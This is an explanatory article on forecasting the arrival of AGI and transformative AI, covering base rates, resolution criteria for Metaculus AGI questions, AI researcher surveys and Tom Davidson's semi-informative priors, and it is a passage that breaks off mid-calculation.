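# Forecasting the arrival of advanced AI with base rates and preconditions

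## Three forecasting methods and what an AI forecast must state

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a certain level of ability or effect on the world, and how probable that is by a given date. Scientists have published such forecasts since at least the 1960s, and most concern one of three events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A technological singularity is a period in which technology or economic output grows at a rapidly increasing rate, usually because machines improve machines.

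The methods for dating these events come from general forecasting, where people use them on elections, wars and building projects. A forecaster can state exactly what will happen and by when, start from how often similar things have happened, and work backwards from the event to what must come first or should already be visible. The essayist Gwern Branwen explains all three in the section "1001 PredictionBook Nights" of *Prediction Markets*. Gwern had recorded more than a thousand predictions on PredictionBook, a website where users attach probabilities to statements and later mark them true or false.

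### Stating the prediction

Gwern splits a prediction into a specification, a due date and a probability. The specification, or wording, should be exact enough that people who disagree would still agree on whether the prediction came true. Gwern tests this by imagining a version of yourself who was raised in the opposite political camp and is as suspicious of you as you are of them. "Obama will be the next President" passes. A prediction that the globe will warm by 1℉ fails, because your opponent can ask when, whether 0.9 degrees counts, what happens if Russia gets colder, and who decides. Gwern's revised prediction is that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.0℉ on average according to the next report of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, though this still omits the year from which to measure.

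Most published opinion is much vaguer. In 2011, when commentators argued over whether the United States would lose its top credit rating, Gwern could not tell if they meant a downgrade by any rating agency, by a majority or by all of them. Standard & Poor's then downgraded the country while the other two large agencies did not, so whether a prediction was correct depended on a detail that few commentators had stated.

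Forecasting sites deal with this through resolution criteria, the written tests for judging a question true or false. These matter even when nobody disputes the facts. In August 2011 the betting site Intrade had a contract on whether Muammar Gaddafi would stop being leader of Libya by the end of the month. Tripoli fell, and everyone accepted that Gaddafi's government had gone. According to a commenter on Gwern's post of the essay on the forum LessWrong, traders still put the chance that Intrade would rule sensibly at only about 67%, though it did.

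Due dates are usually easier to set. For an open-ended prediction, such as that a certain scientist will win a Nobel Prize, Gwern uses the person's life expectancy from an actuarial table as the deadline. Without a deadline, the prediction could never turn out false.

### Base rates and the outside view

To estimate a probability, Gwern always starts with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. One example is a prediction that a level-7 nuclear accident, the worst grade on the international scale, would happen by the end of 2020. Only Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 had reached that level. With Fukushima fresh in the news, it was easy to guess 50% or 60%.

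Two accidents in about 40 years is a rate of about 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of nine years in a row without an accident is 0.95⁹, or 63%. The chance of at least one accident between 2011 and 2020 is therefore about 37%, which Gwern rounds to 40%. A forecaster then adjusts this estimate for conditions in the period, lowering it for safety improvements and the closure of old plants and raising it for the ageing of the remaining reactors. No such accident happened in those nine years, but one outcome is weak evidence for choosing between a forecast of 37% and one of 20%.

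A forecaster takes the base rate from a set of past cases called the reference class, and the choice of which cases to include can change the estimate even when the actual risk is the same. If the forecaster counts 55 years instead of 40, to include the earliest commercial reactors, the same two accidents give a probability of about 3.6% a year and 28% over nine years.

The outside view starts from the record of similar cases, while the inside view judges a case by its own details. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the terms with Amos Tversky, and in *Beware the 'inside view'* he explains them with a forecast that he and his colleagues got wrong. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members each privately wrote down how much longer a finished draft would take. Their answers clustered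 around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had done. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

Minutes earlier, Fox had given an estimate in line with everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own forecast. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the method. He argues that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies, "if the reference class is properly chosen".

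That condition is hard to meet. Steinhardt, in *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), shows how several defensible classes can answer one question. Writing in November 2021, he asked how likely Joe Biden was to be president on November 1, 2024:

- Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full four years, which gives 84%.
- Leaving out five presidents who had left office earlier in their terms than the point Biden had already reached gives 49 of 53, or 92%.
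- Actuarial tables for a man of 78 put the risk of death at 5.1% a year, which leaves about an 85% chance of surviving the term.

Here the classes roughly agree, and Biden was still president on that date. As a warning, Steinhardt cites an article on the 2016 election that placed Donald Trump among candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". No member of that class had ever won, so the base rate was zero, which the article adjusted to 3%. The writer had defined the class in a way that already assumed Trump could not win. Steinhardt recommends using the simplest classes available, or averaging over many, so that no single choice dominates.

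### Working backwards from the event

Backward reasoning means assuming that a prediction comes true and asking what that implies. It can identify preconditions, which must be true before the event can happen, and signs that should already be visible today if the prediction is right. People often look for both at once, but their absence provides different kinds of evidence. An unmet precondition may only need time, while a missing sign counts against the prediction immediately.

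Gwern's clearest example is a prediction, registered in November 2011, that at least one confirmed person would have lived to 130 by 2025. Gwern, who was optimistic about research on ageing, gave it 3%. But anyone who would be 130 in 2025 had to be about 116 already, and the oldest known living person, Besse Cooper, was 115. Unless someone older was found whose age nobody had yet verified, the prediction could not come true, even with a medical breakthrough. A companion prediction, that someone would reach 150 by 2085, required a person then aged 76 to live another 74 years. That was arithmetically possible, but Gwern found it implausible without "a technological singularity of some sort".

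Another prediction, from 2010, was that within ten years at least half of Chinese babies would undergo genetic manipulation or embryo selection to raise their expected intelligence. That meant at least nine million pregnancies a year, which would require hundreds of thousands of gynaecologists, geneticists and laboratory technicians, who need years or decades of training. It would also require parents willing to use the service, when no country in 2010 used in vitro fertilisation for more than a few percent of births. Because these preconditions take so long to meet, a programme on track for the deadline would already have been under way and straining to expand. Gwern knew of none, and concluded that it was already too late to meet the deadline, even if the prediction might come true eventually.

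The argument from ageing is stronger than the one from training times and clinic capacity. Nobody can age faster than one year per year, but training times and clinic capacity reflect current practice, and a technique that needed less of either could in principle have avoided those limits. Market signals are weaker evidence than both. Gwern cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why investors were not putting much more money into solar power if its cost was really falling exponentially, but the cost kept falling steeply.

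### Multiplying the steps

Once a forecaster has a list of preconditions, the chain rule of probability combines them:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second when the first has happened. The second factor is called a conditional probability. Suppose a train runs late on one day in five, and a passenger misses the connection on half of those late days. The chance that the train is late and the passenger misses the connection is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the passenger misses the connection on 12% of all days, multiplying 0.2 by 0.12 would give 2.4%, about a quarter of the right answer, because it ignores that late trains cause missed connections.

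Multiplying many probabilities together gives a smaller number than intuition suggests. Gwern found someone giving 80% to a prediction that Barack Obama would win re-election and Hillary Clinton would broker a two-state peace between Israel and the Palestinians, which would then win her the presidency in 2016. Gwern counts six claims in this prediction. For all six to have an 80% chance of being true, each would need a probability of about 96% on average, given the ones before it. Obama won and Clinton became the nominee, but there was no peace deal and she lost the election.

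The forecaster Eli Lifland used the same arithmetic to estimate the risk that AI with the wrong goals permanently disempowers humanity by 2100, with catastrophic results. He assigned probabilities of 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95% to six conditions, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The product is about 35%, even though no factor is below 75%. LessWrong's guide to forecasting reproduces the estimate.

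A forecaster can abuse this method by splitting an event into ever finer steps and slightly lowering the probability of each, which makes almost anything look improbable. AI forecasters call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Gwern quotes Steven Kaas's joke that anyone who believes they can walk is committing a fallacy, since walking needs dozens of muscles to work together. The method also requires every step to be necessary. If the event can happen in several ways, their probabilities are added together, minus any overlap.

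Adding up the probabilities of separate scenarios can also mislead a forecaster. Someone given a list of ways Iran might be attacked could assign 15% to an Israeli air strike, 5% to Israeli covert operations and 15% to an American air strike, without intending to put the total chance of an attack at 35%. Gwern advises dividing the probability between attack and no attack first, then dividing the attack share among the types of attack.

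### Good, Vinge and the word singularity

The idea of a singularity in human affairs predates any forecast of one. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage does not mention intelligent machines.

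In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

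This is a respectable prediction by Gwern's scheme because it has a demanding definition, a deadline and a probability of at least 50%. The deadline passed without such a machine. Good presented the date as an opinion and did not derive it from a base rate. He got the date wrong even though he correctly identified several of the preconditions. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, which would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement. That is a fair outline of the leading AI systems of the 2020s, although he also suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters.

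The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge introduced "singularity" in its modern sense. According to the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity*, the term's earliest known appearance in print is his January 1983 article in *Omni*, though Vinge remembered first using it on a panel in 1982. He distinguished his meaning from von Neumann's by making the technological creation of something smarter than humans the fundamental cause. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that the technological means for superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. He was more careful in the body of the essay, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no numerical probability. The window ending in 2030 was still open in December 2026.

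### Why AI is a hard case

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Having several routes weakens any argument from preconditions, because showing that one route is blocked lowers the probability of superhuman intelligence only by that route's share. Vinge treated better hardware as essential to the first three routes, but the biological route could do without it. An AI forecast therefore has to state which preconditions apply to every route and which to only one.

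Even a precondition that most routes share may be hard to measure. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion. Most expected hardware to match the brain's power in ten to forty years.

Vinge also predicted that if the singularity was coming, automation would take over higher and higher level jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. If it was not, he expected the growth of hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s. He attached no numbers to these predictions. Processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but total computing power kept growing through chips that do many operations in parallel, so believers and sceptics could each have claimed that the result supported them.

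A more basic problem with base rates is that none of the three events has yet happened in a form that everyone accepts. For an event that has never occurred in n opportunities, Steinhardt describes a rule of thumb that gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) at the next one. Someone who was late to both of their first two meetings gets a 25% chance of being on time for the third. But applying the rule requires a count of opportunities, and it is unclear whether AGI has had one for every year of research, one for every serious project or some other number. The rule also gives 50% to an event that has had no opportunities, which Steinhardt finds too high for, say, the resignation of the first US president. He would take the starting probability from a broader reference class, and points to a report on AI by Tom Davidson as a good example. For the years that follow, Gwern suggests using a "hope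 function" to calculate how confidence should change with each year that passes without the event.

All this is harder to correct in long-range forecasts. According to LessWrong's guide, which cites work by Dillon from 2020, forecasts more than about three years ahead have a poor record. Many AI forecasts extend decades ahead, and forecasters get little feedback before the deadline.

Specifying the event may be the most awkward difficulty, because people can disagree about whether it has happened even while it is happening. In 1993 Vinge described the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. His *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) describes creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and accepts that this might never happen. A machine that outdoes every mathematician but cannot run a kitchen might meet the 1993 description but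 would fail the 2007 one. Vinge's notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* add that in a "soft takeoff" the transition would take years, and that even its exact beginning and end might be debated. A date for the singularity, or for AGI, is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster states which tasks count, how well the machine must do them, who judges, and whether the date marks the start or the end of the change.

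## Defining the event: Metaculus's AGI questions and the survey of AI researchers

Forecasters who fill in those details differently can give dates for AGI that are decades apart. Two widely quoted sources show how large this effect is. Since 2020, Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users and publishes the median, has run two questions with detailed resolution criteria. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked thousands of AI researchers about almost the same event using two different wordings.

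### What Metaculus counts as general AI

The easier question opened in January 2020. In an early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the author wanted a definition tied to existing benchmarks and chose four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
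- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

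One "unified" system has to pass all four. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game, so that a developer cannot simply bundle four specialised programs. The test would be much easier to pass without this rule and the limit on playing time. Specialised programs had already explored all 24 rooms by 2020, but only after the equivalent of years of play.

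Metaculus later changed the title to ask about the first "weakly general" AI system but kept the four tests. In early 2020, anyone who quoted the median as a date for AGI was quoting a forecast for what Metaculus now treats as a lesser milestone.

The harder question, on the first "general AI system", opened in August 2020. Its tasks need only be within the reach of some humans, which allows for much more demanding ones. A copy on the reference site Longterm Wiki, captured on 15 March 2026, shows the opening criteria. The full list requires a system to:

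- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine
- put together a complicated scale model of a car, or something equivalent, from ordinary written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

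Again, a single system must meet every criterion, so each question's date is set by whichever criterion is met last. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four weak criteria an 85% chance of being met by a certain year. If the criteria were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.85⁴, or 52%. But general progress in AI helps with all of them, so the chance of all four lies between 52% and 85%.

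The medians have not moved steadily towards the present. The weak question's median was once 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold. That date passed with the question unresolved. In another snapshot, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median of 1,663 forecasters was 2 May 2027, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from December 2025 to May 2030.

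For the general question, an earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives a median of April 2030, with the middle half running from October 2026 to April 2038. By 15 March 2026, the median on Longterm Wiki's copy of the question had moved later, to September 2032, even though AI had kept improving. The robotics criterion may be part of the reason, since a model can get much better at mathematics and programming without getting any better at assembling a car.

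### Why a question can stay open or close too early

By February 2026, leading AI models had met every criterion of the weak question except the Atari game, according to a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, reported by Blockchain News. But several of the remaining obstacles to resolving the question had little to do with what AI could do.

The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so somebody has to organise an equivalent contest and persuade others that it is equivalent, which leaves plenty of room for dispute. Winning silver meant convincing judges that the human contestant was the machine, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, and Metaculus's administrators looked at transcripts of old contests to work out how hard the judges had tried. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Loebner criterion is the hardest of the four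 because it is the only one with an opponent. By Mollick's count, however, AI met it before the criterion based on a 1984 video game.

The SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in a model's training data, but developers train large models on much of the public internet, which contains far more. A strict judge could therefore fail every leading model on this criterion, however good the model is at mathematics.

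To meet the Montezuma's Revenge requirement, someone has to give a general-purpose model the game, limit its playing time and publish the result, and a company gains little by doing so. One Manifold trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 gave the game and the unified-system rule as the reasons. Someone could make that bet and still think the models are very capable.

The rules allow for the possibility that nobody runs a test. On the general question, as Manifold reproduces it, a public demonstration is enough, but so is a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. These alternatives prevent a defunct contest from keeping the question open forever, but they also replace the tests with somebody's judgment, which the tests were meant to avoid. On the weak question, the official date is the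 day somebody first publicly described the winning system, even if the judges rule much later, so forecasters could learn in 2027 that the event happened in 2026.

A question can also resolve without much changing in the world. A developer could train an existing language model further on SAT problems, pronoun puzzles and one Atari game. The same network could then do all of these and talk about them, so it would arguably count as unified. But it might be no better than before at anything else, and possibly worse.

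The general question is harder to game in this way, but some doubt that it is hard enough. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still pass. The market pays out according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and traders put a 76% chance on the tests proving too weak. Very few people traded, so the number means little, but the market separates the probability that a system passes the tests from the probability that the system is AGI, which a headline about "the Metaculus AGI date" treats as the same.

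### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Metaculus's two questions describe different achievements, so their dates ought to differ. In the AI Impacts survey, the two events are nearly the same.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the survey's third round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. To keep people with strong views on AI from dominating the sample, the invitation described the topic vaguely and offered $50.

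Some bias remains, but it may have made the forecast later, not earlier as people usually suspect when they say such surveys attract enthusiasts. Grace reports in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average. They also expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the others did. On this count, a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

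Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defining it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

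Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the probability that the event has happened by year t, and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. Because the analysts average curves instead of dates, someone who answers "never" lowers the average a little in each year but cannot make the date infinite. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the published year depends partly on the analysts' choices about how to fit the curves and average them.

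The 1,714 respondents who estimated when machines could do every task gave a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who estimated when machines could automate every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The dates by which they gave a 10% chance were also ten years apart, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

Logic suggests the opposite order, if there is any gap at all. An occupation consists of tasks, including the tasks of combining the others and deciding which comes next. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the probability of full automation by any year should be at least as high as the probability of machines mastering every task by then. The questions were also assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average.

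Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who expected a war or some other upheaval had a reason to give later dates for occupations. People asked about occupations also had to consider particular jobs first (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and then one they chose themselves as likely to be among the last automated). Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may make the automation of all jobs seem further away. Others may have considered physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have estimated when employers would actually replace their staff.

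*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lends some support to that last explanation. It says the occupations estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey question told people to ignore deployment. If specialists writing a review can misread the question, some of the 774 researchers filling in a long questionnaire probably misread it too.

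### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecasts also depended on how the question was framed, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of mastering every task. The other half estimated the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The two formats should produce the same curve. Someone who thinks the chance reaches 50% in 15 years should give more than 50% when asked about 20 years. But counting from 2023, the people who supplied years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34, in 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both formats equal weight and matches neither group's answer. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier rounds and do not know which format is more accurate.

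They treat such effects as evidence that these forecasts are not an accurate guide to when the event will happen. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

The survey shows that researchers came to expect AI sooner between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, although it cannot establish how soon they expected it. The forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. That is less than the 17-year difference between the two question formats, but both rounds used the same mix of formats, so the format cannot explain the change. Even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with a combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

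### Newer surveys

AI Impacts asked its questions again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business site, gives the new dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The analysis covers 1,580 people, from a response rate of 10%. Placing the four rounds side by side shows how persistent the gap is:

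| Round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The newest answers were more than 18 months old at publication. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues.

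One of the survey's narrower questions asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents in December 2024 expected this in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The 2054 date was also later than the same survey's date for machines outdoing people at every task. Both dates could be right, because a machine could surpass every living mathematician and still fail at a problem that has defeated all of them, but they give little sign that respondents had one consistent picture in mind.

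Surveys from 2026 that used other definitions widen the range of dates further. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveyed experts and people with strong forecasting records. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP defined AGI as AI that surpasses experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050.

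In October the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls in the three-to-five-year range, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

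That is about two decades before LEAP's date, but the respondents and the definitions both differ, and the Cybernews sample is small. Asking much the same people about two milestones gives a cleaner comparison. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current job by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. Both milestones sound like descriptions of very advanced AI, but many people evidently think that making a Nobel-level discovery will be easier for AI than doing most of their own job.

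Some forecasters don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report grades its own past predictions and counts every condition, not just the easiest. That is a good rule, but it can't be applied to "AGI 2027", which has no conditions. Others avoid the term and name their own milestones, such as Anthropic's "powerful AI" or the AI Futures Project's "automated coder".

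### Precision against relevance

The obvious remedy is to write better definitions, but that takes a great deal of effort. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere, a forecaster, reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise. Forecasters can put in the effort to define the term, or they can leave it loose and accept that they are talking about slightly different things. Sempere likes neither option, though he thinks forecasting works best with clear definitions.

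Besides taking effort, a precise question may miss what people wanted to know. Sempere uses the share of labour that machines have automated as an example. A company may never automate an existing restaurant, but may design a new menu and a new kind of restaurant around what machines do well. Portable music players did not automate concert halls either. The number of today's tasks that machines have taken over could change little while the industry around those tasks changes completely.

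The opposite failure has already happened with benchmarks. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then, and there were none. Anyone using FrontierMath as a proxy for economic transformation would have concluded that most of the transformation had already happened.

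A forecast on a precise question can be shown to be wrong, which is a great advantage. If the September solution holds up, nobody can defend the researchers' forecast of 2054 by saying that they meant a different kind of problem. Benaich could still defend "AGI 2027" by saying that he meant something different by AGI.

A forecaster can connect a proxy to the vaguer event by estimating how much the proxy would prove. If Q stands for the proxy question resolving by some date, then

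P(AGI) = P(Q) × P(AGI given Q) + P(not Q) × P(AGI given not Q)

Metaculus's median gives the general question a 50% chance of resolving by September 2032, and the Manifold market implies a 24% chance that the market's creator would call the winning system AGI. The first term is therefore 0.5 × 0.24, or 12%. The forecaster then has to add the chance that AGI arrives while the tests remain unpassed, perhaps because nobody has attempted the model car test. The Manifold figure is far too weak to make the total reliable. Still, writing out the sum shows that a precise proxy doesn't remove the vague judgment but moves it into the conditional probabilities, where other people can see and dispute it.

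Sempere prefers to respond by asking several overlapping questions at once, an idea he credits to *Future Indices*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. A forecaster might ask about a long Turing test, the share of remote jobs that AI can do and the cost of doing them, and then combine the answers into an index. If the Turing test never takes place, or a company trains its model specially for one of the tests, the other questions are still informative. Sempere thinks this captures a fuzzy concept better than any single question can. He also warns that it takes more resources, that near-identical questions are dull to forecast, and that some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous no matter how many questions forecasters ask.

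The forecasts themselves have become cheaper since he wrote. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on conventional questions, so people no longer need to spend thousands of dollars and several weeks on a team of experts. It also says that users of prediction markets and Metaculus keep running into gamed resolution criteria, and cheap custom questions let people write their own criteria. But somebody still has to run the tests and judge the results, which for AGI was always the larger expense.

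### Turning "AGI by 2030" into a bet

Two people who disagree about "AGI by 2030" can find gaps in the definition by asking how they might lose unfairly, as in Gwern's test of the suspicious opponent. "By 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. The believer might lose because robots are clumsy or because nobody runs the test. The sceptic might lose because a model was trained specially for the exam, a human secretly helped it, or a company announced that it had built AGI.

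LEAP's definition is a good starting point because it already excludes physical work and sets both a standard and a price. The bet might then read:

> By 31 December 2030, one AI system will beat a professional from the top tenth of the relevant field on at least 180 of 200 work tasks, at no more than five times the professional's fee for each task. After the developer has finished training the system, the judges will draw the tasks at random from the non-physical tasks in a public database of occupations. The system may use other software but not human help. Each side appoints one judge, and those two choose a third. The judges compare the work without knowing who or what produced it, and decide by majority. The believer may call for one test before 1 July 2030. If the believer never does, the sceptic wins.

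A system is less likely to pass by luck if the test has more tasks. One that could beat the professionals on only 85% of all such tasks would have about a 3% chance of reaching 180 out of 200. With 40 tasks and a pass mark of 36, its chance would be about one in four. But if each task takes a professional a day and costs $1,000, the professionals' work on the longer test would cost $200,000, not counting the judges' pay. The bettors would have to agree in advance on who pays for it, or accept a shorter test with a greater chance of a lucky pass.

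A system could also meet the bet's terms without being able to hold a job for a year, learn a company's habits or fix a sink. A believer who thinks AGI must include those abilities should not sign, and neither should a sceptic who would still deny that the system was AGI after losing.

Sempere observes that if people bet on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, they have an incentive to bet no, because winnings are worth less in a world where everyone is rich. The believer in this bet has a milder form of the same problem. One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. At even odds, the sceptic hands over $1,000 today. If the system passes, the believer keeps the money and will have had the use of it before the world changed. If it does not, the believer pays back $2,000 plus interest in January 2031.

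## Tom Davidson's base rate for artificial general intelligence

AGI has no track record from which to estimate the probability that it will arrive. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson gives a way to estimate a starting probability without one. He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

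A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence specific to a case. Davidson calls his prior semi-informative because it uses general knowledge about how long research takes but ignores what AI systems can do. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Every year this person hears how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to someone building AGI by the end of 2036.

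### Laplace's rule of succession

The rule of thumb that gives an event a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n failures comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of N days, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The rule assumes that each day has the same chance of a sunrise, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the first day. It works as if you had seen one success and one failure before you started counting.

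For AGI, each year is a trial, and the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 were all failures. The chance for 2021 is therefore 1/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because every number in between cancels. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule's moderate-looking figure for 2036 is too high because its early estimates are far too high. Applied at the end of 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in 1957 and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects very rarely succeed that fast.

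The results also depend on the arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts, because the first trial has a 50% chance of success whatever its length. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

In the shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson points out the same flaw in the common argument that something which has lasted X years will probably last about another X. We don't expect a month-old building to come down next month, because we know how long buildings usually stand.

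### Choosing the starting probability

The remedy is to keep Laplace's method but replace the 50%. Let f be the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success you would have given to the first trial before anybody tried. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. With a smaller f, failures lower the estimate less. Suppose you arrive in an unfamiliar country and it stays dry for ten days. If you began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day, your estimate should fall to 1/12. If you began at 1/50, it should fall only to 1/60, because you already expected ten dry days.

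The formula comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves that can describe uncertainty about a probability. Each curve has two parameters, a and b, which act as counts of imaginary successes and failures. The estimate starts at a/(a + b) and becomes a/(a + b + n) after n real failures. Setting a = 1 makes f equal to 1/(1 + b) and gives the formula above.

Davidson tests other values of a, starting from a first-trial probability of 1/100. With a = 0.1, fifty years of failure cut the estimate to 1/600, which he considers far too large a drop. With a = 10, a hundred years of failure cut it only to 1/110, which he considers too small a drop. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

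His best guess for f is 1/300. By the end of 2020 the chance for the next year was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of sixteen more failures is

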